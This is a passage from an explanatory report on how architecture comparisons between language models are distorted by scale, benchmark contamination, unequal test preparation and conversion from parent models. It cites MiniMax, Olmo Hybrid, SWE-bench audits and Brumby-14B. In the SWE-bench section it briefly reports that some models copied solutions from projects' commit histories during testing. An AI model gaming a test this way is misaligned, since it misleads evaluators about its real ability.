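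The way a task is written can also remove the difficulty. The proof that tracking a chess game is hard applies to notation that gives only the squares each piece moves from and to, and standard notation may make the task easier. The ranking changes again on some simpler tasks. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that ordinary state space models easily solve the "flip-flop" task, in which a model has to remember the most recently stored bit and ignore everything since. Transformers have trouble with this task. A claim that one design is better at state tracking therefore means little unless it specifies the task.

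### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese AI company MiniMax ran into such a hidden difference after it had built a large hybrid. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model, from January 2025, combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a type of linear attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes early trials with 1 billion parameters, in which hybrids that used full attention in every eighth layer gave promising results. But the company's M2 model, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. M2 has 230 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active for each token.

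MiniMax (2025) explained the decision in a blog post. During the development of Text-01, the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on four standard benchmarks (MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and LongBench). At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information in sequence. The post doesn't give the benchmark scores or the number of parameters at which the deficits appeared, so outsiders can't judge how large the deficits were or how big a trial would have revealed them.

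MiniMax doesn't explain why multi-hop reasoning suffered, but it may be because small differences compound over several steps. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model with full attention finds each needed fact 99% of the time and a hybrid does so 95% of the time. Their scores would differ by 4 points on questions that need one fact, but by 18 points on questions that need five ($0.99^5 = 95\%$ and $0.95^5 = 77\%$). The same weakness could be almost undetectable in small models. If their success rates per fact were 60% and 56%, they would score 8% and 6% on five-fact questions, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

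Once MiniMax knew about the weakness, it built smaller tests for it and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on those tests. The company still couldn't tell whether the tests would predict performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. Software was another reason for the decision, because linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and the tools for running it efficiently were less mature.

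MiniMax's later technical report has numbers, but for a different kind of hybrid. In sliding-window attention, each token can draw only on a limited stretch of recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a hybrid that uses sliding windows in some of its layers:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
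| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same task with 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from English with a grammar book in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The first three rows alone would have supported the hybrid design, which needs less compute. The report also lists twelve benchmarks for the two versions after fine-tuning. Full attention averaged 52.1 and the hybrid 51.0, but individual results differed much more. On a simulated customer service task for a telecom company, the hybrid scored 21.0 and full attention 32.5. On a similar task for a retailer, the hybrid led by 67.5 to 62.3. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The hybrid's losses at long context are more convincing because they appeared on several tests.

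The sliding-window results may not apply to models trained with sliding windows from the start. MiniMax had taken a model trained with full attention and continued its training with sliding windows. It found that the attention patterns used for retrieval had formed early and were hard to change afterwards. By contrast, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that sliding-window hybrids matched or beat full attention when they included a learned "sink", which lets a token give little or no attention to the others. MiniMax had also tried adding sinks, but says they were not the issue in its case.

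Some readers took M2 as proof that more efficient forms of attention had failed. tscholak (2025), a developer whose team builds hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had not said this. In its post, MiniMax wrote that it was still working on efficient attention and expected it to become more useful as texts grew longer. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention.

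### Evidence in favour of hybrids

Alibaba's Qwen team made the opposite choice from MiniMax at about the same time. Its Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of ordinary attention and activates 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. The newsletter item *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports that it performed about as well as conventional models with 32 billion parameters and took less than a tenth of the computation to train. But Marie (2026) writes in *Qwen3.5* that it did worse than the team's own Qwen3 32B. Qwen3-Next was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Qwen3 32B on 36 trillion, so the comparison doesn't show whether the architecture was at fault.

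In February 2026 the Qwen team released Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters and, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, roughly the same three-to-one mix of layers. This is good evidence that such a hybrid can work at a large scale, but we can't tell whether full attention would have been better, because there is no public version of the model that uses it. Merrill, Li and colleagues also count Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear among the large hybrids with encouraging results, but say that the field still lacked a controlled comparison at scale.

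Olmo Hybrid was an attempt to provide one. The starting point was Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters in which three quarters of the layers use sliding windows. The researchers replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept most of the training the same. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU after 49% fewer tokens. On RULER, a set of retrieval and related tasks in long texts, the ranking depended on length:

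| Length of text (tokens) | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| 8,000 | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 90.0 |
| 64,000 | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Both columns use the same method for adapting the models to long texts. The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points comes from the hybrid's score of 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, which it reached with a different method.

These results don't contradict MiniMax's. Both Olmo models have full attention in only a quarter of their layers, so the experiment compares two options for the other three quarters. It favours Gated DeltaNet over sliding windows, but it doesn't include a model with full attention in every layer.

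### How rankings change with scale

Developers can't train every candidate design at full size, so they run small trials and extrapolate. They usually assume that a model's loss falls as a power of the computation $C$ used to train it. Suppose the loss is $4C^{-0.05}$ for an incumbent and $5C^{-0.06}$ for a newcomer, with $C$ in arbitrary units. The newcomer starts out worse but improves faster:

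| Computation | Incumbent's loss | Newcomer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| $10^9$ | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The curves meet where $C^{0.06-0.05} = 5/4$, so

$$C = 1.25^{1/0.01} = 1.25^{100} \approx 4.9 \times 10^9$$

A developer who ran trials only up to $10^6$ would see the new architecture do worse every time, sometimes by 9% or more, and would probably drop it.

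Fitting the curves and extrapolating is better than picking the winner of the small trials, but the crossing point is extremely sensitive to the exponents. If they differ by 0.008 instead of 0.010, the curves meet at $1.25^{125}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$, which is more than 250 times as much computation. If they differ by 0.012, the curves meet at about $1.2 \times 10^8$. An exponent of 0.060 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.058 because, over a hundredfold range of computation, their predictions diverge by less than 1% (a factor of $100^{0.002}$). Changes in the training data or the learning rate could easily have a larger effect.

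Real architectures do improve at different rates. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. One of the ten was the Evolved Transformer, a variant that an automated search had found. Its scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, compare with those of the ordinary transformer as follows:

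| Size | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The early leads are small enough to be due to chance, and the paired models don't have exactly the same number of parameters. But a researcher who tested only the sizes in the first two rows would not have seen the deficit at larger sizes. Of the ten architectures, the ordinary transformer scaled best, although it wasn't the best model at every size.

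Tay and colleagues also found that models with the same pre-training loss can differ in usefulness. The largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had the same pre-training loss as the large ordinary transformer. After fine-tuning, it scored 68.0 on SuperGLUE, while the ordinary transformer scored 78.3. So even an accurate forecast of a new model's loss can be a poor guide to its benchmark scores.

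The transformer's own advantage also grew with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it largely replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Small experiments would have shown the transformer ahead but greatly understated its advantage at larger scales.

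Recent scaling studies of hybrids are more careful, though their extrapolations remain uncertain. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of data for each. They fitted the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents they found for the three designs were too close to tell apart statistically. When they gave all three the same exponent of 0.22, the hybrid had a clearly lower $B$ than the transformer, 83.7 against 94.9.

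If that is the only difference, the hybrid needs fewer tokens by a constant factor of $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, and the curves never cross. If the exponents can also differ, the same data imply that the hybrid's saving grows from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. In that case, the purely recurrent model needs more data than the transformer at 1 billion parameters but is projected to need about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. This projected reversal depends on differences between exponents that the experiment couldn't establish.

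Checks against larger models indicate how far off the fitted formulas may be. The formulas predicted the loss of the two Olmo models with 7 billion parameters to within 0.3%, but the error was 1.7% for a transformer with 32 billion. The projected gap between the hybrid and the transformer at $10^{22}$ operations is 1.8%, and its confidence interval includes zero.

For some designs, the exponents can't be compared. A looping model uses each parameter several times, so the parameter count $N$ doesn't mean the same thing as in an ordinary transformer. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the lowest loss each design reaches with a given amount of computation.

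That comparison is fairer, but it still concerns average loss. Even if the purely recurrent model overtakes the transformer at 70 billion parameters, the projection does not cover recall. A smaller model of the same design got almost a third of its lookups wrong in a list of 128 bits.

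## How unequal exposure to test material distorts a comparison

Two models with the same architecture can get very different scores if only one of them trained on material related to the test. When the architectures differ as well, readers can easily mistake the effect of that material for an effect of the architecture.

The most obvious case is contamination with the test itself, where the training data contain the exact questions and answers. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model could solve a share $s$ of the questions unaided and has memorised a share $m$ of the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score is

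$$s' = s + m(1-s)$$

because recall helps only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Equal contamination therefore doesn't cancel out. If two models have each memorised a fifth of the answers, one that deserves 50% scores 60% and one that deserves 80% scores 84%, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much training on test material can raise scores. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six entire benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored higher than both, averaging 61.2% without having seen the answers.

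Training data can also contain paraphrased questions, worked solutions, or datasets derived from the test. A model can learn a method or a crucial fact from these without seeing the original wording. Many developers filter their data by looking for strings that match test questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that paraphrases get past such filters.

Finally, a model can train on the test task without seeing any test item. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the test during training. For example, developers might add thousands of lettered multiple-choice questions to the training data, none of them from MMLU. More subtly, they might choose the mix of training data by how well trial models do on benchmarks, as Google did for Gemma and Meta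 did for Llama 3. Training on the test task is legitimate and, unlike memorisation, also raises scores on new questions of the same type.

### Whether the incumbent or the newcomer gains more

A company that has refined a model family for years has usually tuned its training data against the same benchmarks many times. Its models may also have been trained on more of the material behind a test. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of optimisation problems taken from research papers, tested whether twelve models could describe each paper's problem and algorithm from its title alone. Claude Fable 5's answers showed signs of prior exposure to 103 papers (57.2%), while no other model's did for more than 30. Exposure to a paper doesn't prove that a model used it, and the top models still led when the researchers excluded the affected tasks.

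Large language models can have a similar advantage over specialised architectures. Rezaee cites work on predictions from data tables in which some of the language models' strong results could not be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark. TabPFN, a rival design without a language model, was trained mainly on synthetic tables, so its training data is much less likely to include a well-known public dataset.

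Unequal exposure can also favour the new architecture. The training data for a model built this year probably includes a more recent copy of the web, which contains more discussion of existing tests. If its developers also trained it on an older model's outputs, it may have indirectly learned test material from the older model's training data. NVIDIA's study of Mamba avoided these problems by training every model on the same data, but that is rarely possible when the models come from different companies.

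### Rewritten tests

Readers can't tell from a high score how much of it comes from exposure to test material. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) looked at 52 benchmarks used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that on 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%. They write that it is generally unknown whether the main reason was ability or contamination.

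One way to check whether exposure to a test has raised a model's score is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from people who used no language models to write them. To check that the two sets were comparable, they showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more new problems than old ones (4.36 compared with 4.07), so the new set wasn't harder.

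The most affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems, and models in the same family tended to show similar drops. Almost every version and size of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern to a lesser extent, and the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps could reason to some extent. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times its parameters.

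The strongest models' small gaps don't prove that their training data were clean. By the formula above, a model that can solve 95% of the problems unaided gains only one point from memorising a fifth of the answers. The Mistral results support this reading. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), an audit, found larger gaps when it compared 89 programming tasks with versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower on the modified tasks, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 15.8 points lower. The audit also found that some base models, which have had only general pre-training, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. The reproduced answers are stronger evidence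 of contamination than the lower scores, because a small change to a task can also make it harder.

*CleanScore* (2026) describes a check for whether a model has already seen the test questions. The auditor writes two new versions of each question and looks for questions where a model gets the public version right and both new versions wrong. If several models show this pattern on the same question, the new versions are probably harder or leave out something the models need. The check is less reliable for a new architecture. Suppose four transformers and one model with a fixed-size state take the test, and the new versions are longer in a way that hurts only the fixed-size-state model. Only that model then shows the pattern, so it looks contaminated even if it never saw the public questions.

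### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination does more damage when a test contains faulty items, as it did in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released this set of 500 problems in 2024, after engineers had checked them, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. For each problem, a model must fix a real issue in open-source Python software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In most of the faulty problems, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests, for example, imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name.

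About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If solving them requires inside information, a model without it can score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Training on the original fix gives a model that information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the task didn't ask for. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

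Models from other companies had also been exposed to the material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini sometimes did so when given only the task's ID. A new model trained on little open-source code would lose points on such problems even if it were better at programming.

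OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it includes tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, a fault that raises scores.

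Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for another reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code. This leak happens during the test, so a model could exploit it even if its training data contained no test material.

### How auditors look for contamination

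The main detection methods need different kinds of access to the model, and most of them are harder to use on a new design or a closed model:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Difficulty with a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | The training data | Companies rarely share them |
| Measuring how probable the model finds the test text | Exact token likelihoods | A diffusion model gives only a bound, and a closed model may give nothing |
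| Asking the model to complete test items | Written answers | Some designs have more practice at filling gaps |
| Rewriting the questions | Answers | The new wording may be harder for one design |
| Comparing questions from before and after the end of training | Answers and the true end date | Few questions are newer than a recent model |
| Searching the web for the questions | Nothing from the model | The result doesn't show what this model read |

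Developers can search their own training data thoroughly for test material. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. The search left out the reference answers, so it could miss a solution that had leaked without its question. Outsiders usually can't search the training data. A different *Position* paper from 2025, which calls on developers to report how much their training data overlap with tests, notes that most models have no public figures for this overlap.

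The likelihood method relies on models' tendency to give higher probability to text they have seen. For each model, the GSM1k study computed the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test questions, a measure closely related to bits per byte. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps between their scores on the old and new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But the Llemma models had a minimal gap, even though they gave the test text high probability and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with feedback on each step of a solution, had one of the largest gaps although it gave the test text fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that the feedback had leaked correct lines of reasoning.

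Checking for contamination by the average log-likelihood a model assigns to each character of the test set would probably miss it in a diffusion language model. In the GSM1k study, each extra percentage point of gap between a model's GSM8k and GSM1k scores went with an increase of 0.012 in this average, so even an 8-point gap corresponds to only about 0.1 per character. If a diffusion model's likelihood bound is loose by that much, its measured average could be no higher than an uncontaminated transformer's even if the model were heavily contaminated.

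Completion tests check whether a model has seen test material without using likelihoods. The auditor removes part of a test item that nobody could work out from the rest, such as one of the wrong options, and asks the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports trying this on three leading models, which succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with existing benchmarks. A masked diffusion model is trained entirely by filling in blanks, so it might do better on this test than a transformer that had seen the same material.

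A web search at least shows whether a question has been available for models to read. In *BenchMarker* (2026), GPT-5 judged pages found through Google. It was right about 86% of the questions it marked as contaminated, but it missed many other contaminated ones. *Test of Time* (2025) reviews another method, which compares older questions with newer ones. This works only if the newer questions are equally hard.

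### Giving every model the same preparation

Training on the test task is even harder to detect, because the training data need not contain any test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed correcting for it by giving every model the same additional training before the test.

They used 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention practices of this kind. To compare the two groups at equal computing power, they fitted

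$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used for pre-training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and $r$ is the chance score. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage. They then fine-tuned every model on the same material and repeated the comparison. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems.

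| Comparison | Advantage before equal training | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer over older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with task training over those without, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with task training over those without, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The researchers deliberately gave some older models task training, which produced a gap much like the real one, and then removed the gap by training both groups. Before equal training, Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2, and Pythia had scored no better than chance. Afterward, all three model families improved with computing power along almost the same line.

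Another experiment suggests that the newer models had neither memorised MMLU nor learned more facts. Their lead on MMLU fell to 0.8 points in the cloze format, which has no lettered options. Conversely, on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a set of school questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), the newer models had almost no advantage in the standard cloze format but led by 11 to 12 points when the questions had lettered options.

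In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training 1,464 separate versions. They measured agreement between two benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correction raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on 88% of pairs on average, up from 76%. The share of variance explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%. Some of the secondary patterns in capability indexes may therefore reflect preparation rather than distinct abilities. These results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to help many models.

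The choice of training material can distort the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from different sources, and its score on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative, which needs no training set, applies reinforcement learning first to a single example with a known answer, then to the test questions, rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The choice of example changed scores by less than 1 point.

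Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a Qwen mathematics model with versions that other teams had trained to reason better. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the original model's. After equal preparation, the difference almost vanished, although one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. The published scores came from other teams' tests, so differences in test settings may account for some of the 27 points.

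### Equal preparation across architectures

All the models in these three studies are transformers, so it is uncertain how well the correction works between architectures. The same training data may not prepare different architectures equally well, since the pure Mamba models got off to a slow start with the lettered format. Several models in the 2025 study got worse after fine-tuning at the standard learning rate, and the researchers had to use a rate ten times lower. Nobody may know the right rate for a new architecture, so a fair test would try several for each model. Some companies also don't let outsiders fine-tune their models.

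A small example with invented numbers shows how a ranking can reverse. Suppose a test has four lettered options per question. The incumbent knows the answers to 60% of the questions and the newcomer knows 68%. When the incumbent knows an answer it turns it into the right letter 95% of the time, while the newcomer, which has had little practice with the format, manages only 70%. Both guess on the remaining questions and get a quarter of them right. The incumbent's score is $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.43 \times 0.25$, or 67.8%. Equal training then raises both models' success with the format to 97%:

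| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 60% | 68% |
| Score before equal training | 67.8% | 60.7% |
| Score after equal training | 68.7% | 74.5% |

The newcomer goes from 7 points behind to almost 6 points ahead. But equal training doesn't remove memorised answers. If the incumbent had also memorised a fifth of the answers, it would score 74.9% after the same training and still appear slightly better. A fair comparison therefore needs new questions as well as equal training.

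### When preparation is a real skill

One objection is that preparation is part of what makes a model good. Practice makes a programmer better at fixing bugs, and no employer would discount the skill because it came from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly agree. They compare task training to altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which the organisers never banned.

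The objection is right when the test resembles the work and the buyer will use the model as delivered. A company choosing a model to fix bugs should care how well it fixes new bugs, whatever the reason. The objection fails when people take the score as evidence about an architecture, or about tasks for which nobody prepared the model. Changing a test's form while keeping its content is one way to tell these situations apart. When MMLU was changed this way, the newer models' lead mostly disappeared, so they had gained skill at answering lettered questions, which few users need. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead when the models were equally prepared, so its training probably taught it more than familiarity with the test.

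For safety decisions, a score without preparation can dangerously understate what a model can do. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, Wang and Heckel found that base models did poorly at first but became about as accurate as human doctors after preparation with a single labelled example. Anyone can fine-tune a model with a new architecture once its weights are public, so a developer deciding whether to release them should look at the score after preparation.

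## What a converted or distilled model inherits from its parent

Training a large language model from scratch costs more than most young companies can raise, so a developer with a new kind of attention often takes a finished open-weight transformer, replaces its attention layers with the new kind, and trains the result further. The converted model has a new architecture and may score well on knowledge tests almost at once, but most of that knowledge comes from the original transformer, its parent.

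### How conversion works

Each transformer layer consists mainly of attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. If the model represents a token by $d$ numbers, standard attention uses four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ parameters. The feed-forward network expands the $d$ numbers to $4d$ and compresses them back to $d$, which takes $8d^2$ parameters. A developer who discards all the attention parameters still keeps the feed-forward network, which has two thirds of the layer's parameters and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Many developers also keep the old attention matrices as starting values for the new mechanism.

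Straight after the swap, the feed-forward networks receive inputs unlike those they trained on, so the model may write badly until further training repairs it. The developer can use ordinary next-token prediction for this, or can train the converted model to copy the parent's probabilities, which is a form of distillation. For each position in a text, the training then reduces

$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

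where $p(x)$ is the parent's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ is the converted model's. Suppose the parent gives "Paris" 0.9 and everything else 0.1, while the converted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Treating the alternatives as one token, $D$ is $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25$, or 0.23 nats, and it falls to zero when the two models agree. The parent's answer is the target even where the parent is wrong.

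This repair can require little training. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Millidge, 2026) describes a sparse attention method from the company Zyphra that arranges summaries of the earlier keys in a tree. For each new token, the method searches the tree from the top down and retrieves only a few keys. Existing models needed about a billion tokens of distillation to adopt the method, and they maintained their performance on long-context retrieval, mathematics, reasoning and programming tasks.

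A billion tokens is 1/36,000 of what Qwen3 32B trained on. That is too little text to teach a model mathematics and programming from scratch, so these abilities must have come from the parents. The result is good evidence that the tree finds the keys the parent's attention would have used, but very little evidence about how well a model would learn if it had the tree from the beginning.

*Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) tests separately whether a new kind of attention can be distilled into a finished model and whether a model can learn with it without a parent. The method sorts keys into nested clusters, so that a token can score whole groups of keys at once. One variant, D-LSA, is added to finished models by distillation. In Qwen-3.8-27B, a D-LSA layer processed a prompt of 10 million tokens 72.4 times as fast as full attention, with similar accuracy across a variety of tasks.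 The other variant, N-LSA, is trained without a parent, on next-token prediction alone. It matched the accuracy of full attention, and each layer trained 1.6 times as fast on texts of 128,000 tokens. This speed-up is much smaller, but only the N-LSA result is evidence about whether a model can learn with this kind of attention.

Conversion can also make a design look worse than it is. This may have happened with MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid, because the model had learned retrieval with full attention before it was converted.

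### Brumby-14B and its parent

The sparse methods above still keep every key and value, so the converted model can look up the same details as its parent, provided the selection works. In October 2025, the startup Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a more drastic conversion that replaces all of Qwen3-14B's attention with "power retention", which has a fixed-size state.

Power retention is a relative of linear attention that raises the match between a query and a key to a power. With a power of 2, the match can be rewritten as

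$$(q \cdot k)^2 = \phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$$

where $\phi$ lists the products of all pairs of numbers in its input. An input of 128 numbers gives $128 \times 129/2$, or 8,256, distinct products. The state then has room for 8,256 keys at right angles to one another, compared with 128 in plain linear attention. That is a much larger memory, but still a finite one.

Retraining took about 60 hours on 32 graphics processors and cost about 4,000 dollars. Manifest AI acknowledged that this price was possible only because the model started from existing weights. It also published the parent's scores next to Brumby's, in percent:

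| Test | Qwen3-14B | Brumby-14B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions, four options) | 78 | 71 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 55 | 36 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 81 | 77 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 75 | 57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84 | 88 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54 | 62 |

Brumby scores 71% on MMLU, 7 points below its parent. Readers who saw only Brumby's column might conclude that power retention learns exam knowledge fairly well. Correcting for guessing shows the loss more clearly. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest among $n$ options, it scores $k + (1-k)/n$. By this formula, the parent could answer 71% of the MMLU questions without guessing and Brumby 61%, so Brumby kept 87% of the parent's knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, the shares are 50% and 29%, so Brumby kept only 58%.

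Part of that loss may be in the ability to answer multiple-choice questions rather than in knowledge. Both exams ask for a lettered answer, a skill that NVIDIA's Mamba models were slow to learn. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) switched off a single attention head (one of the many parallel units that make up attention) in a pruned Llama model. Its MMLU score dropped from 66% to 25%, the level of guessing. A conversion that damages a few such heads could make a model appear to have forgotten almost everything. Testing both parent and child without lettered options would help to separate the two kinds of loss.

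Brumby can't have simply inherited its gains in mathematics, because its parent scored lower. The gains most likely came from the data Manifest AI used for retraining, though the scores alone don't rule out a benefit from the new layers.

### SubQ 1.1 Small

SubQ comes from Subquadratic, a Miami startup that emerged in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding and claimed to have removed the quadratic cost of attention. Subquadratic built the model on a transformer, although The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quotes its chief executive, Justin Dangel, as expecting that nobody will build on transformers in a few years.

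Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) says the company started from an open-weight model, replaced its dense attention with Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), and trained it on roughly a trillion more tokens of books, long documents and code. SSA selects which earlier tokens to use based on their content, and the company says the compute needed for both selection and attention grows only in proportion to the text's length. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues' *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* doesn't explain how the selection works or name the parent model.

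The parent model had a context window of 262,000 tokens. The team extended this to 512,000, then 1 million, then 2 million, by rescaling the way the model encodes positions and training it further between steps. They used most of the trillion training tokens at the 1-million-token stage. The last phase used synthetic retrieval tasks, reasoning problems, code and general instructions.

Subquadratic compared the finished model with several commercial ones:

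| Test | SubQ 1.1 Small | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 85.4% | 87.5% | 92% | 93.2% |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@4 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 92% |
| AutomationBench Finance | 13% | 8% | 16% | 18% |

The parent isn't in the table. Its context window of 262,000 tokens is a clue to its identity, but several open-weight models have a window that size, including some of Alibaba's Qwen models.

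**GPQA Diamond.** Without the parent's score, the 85.4% on these graduate science questions has no clear meaning. Let $p$ be the share of questions the parent answers correctly, $r$ the share of those that survive conversion, and $g$ what later training adds. The final score is

$$s = rp + g$$

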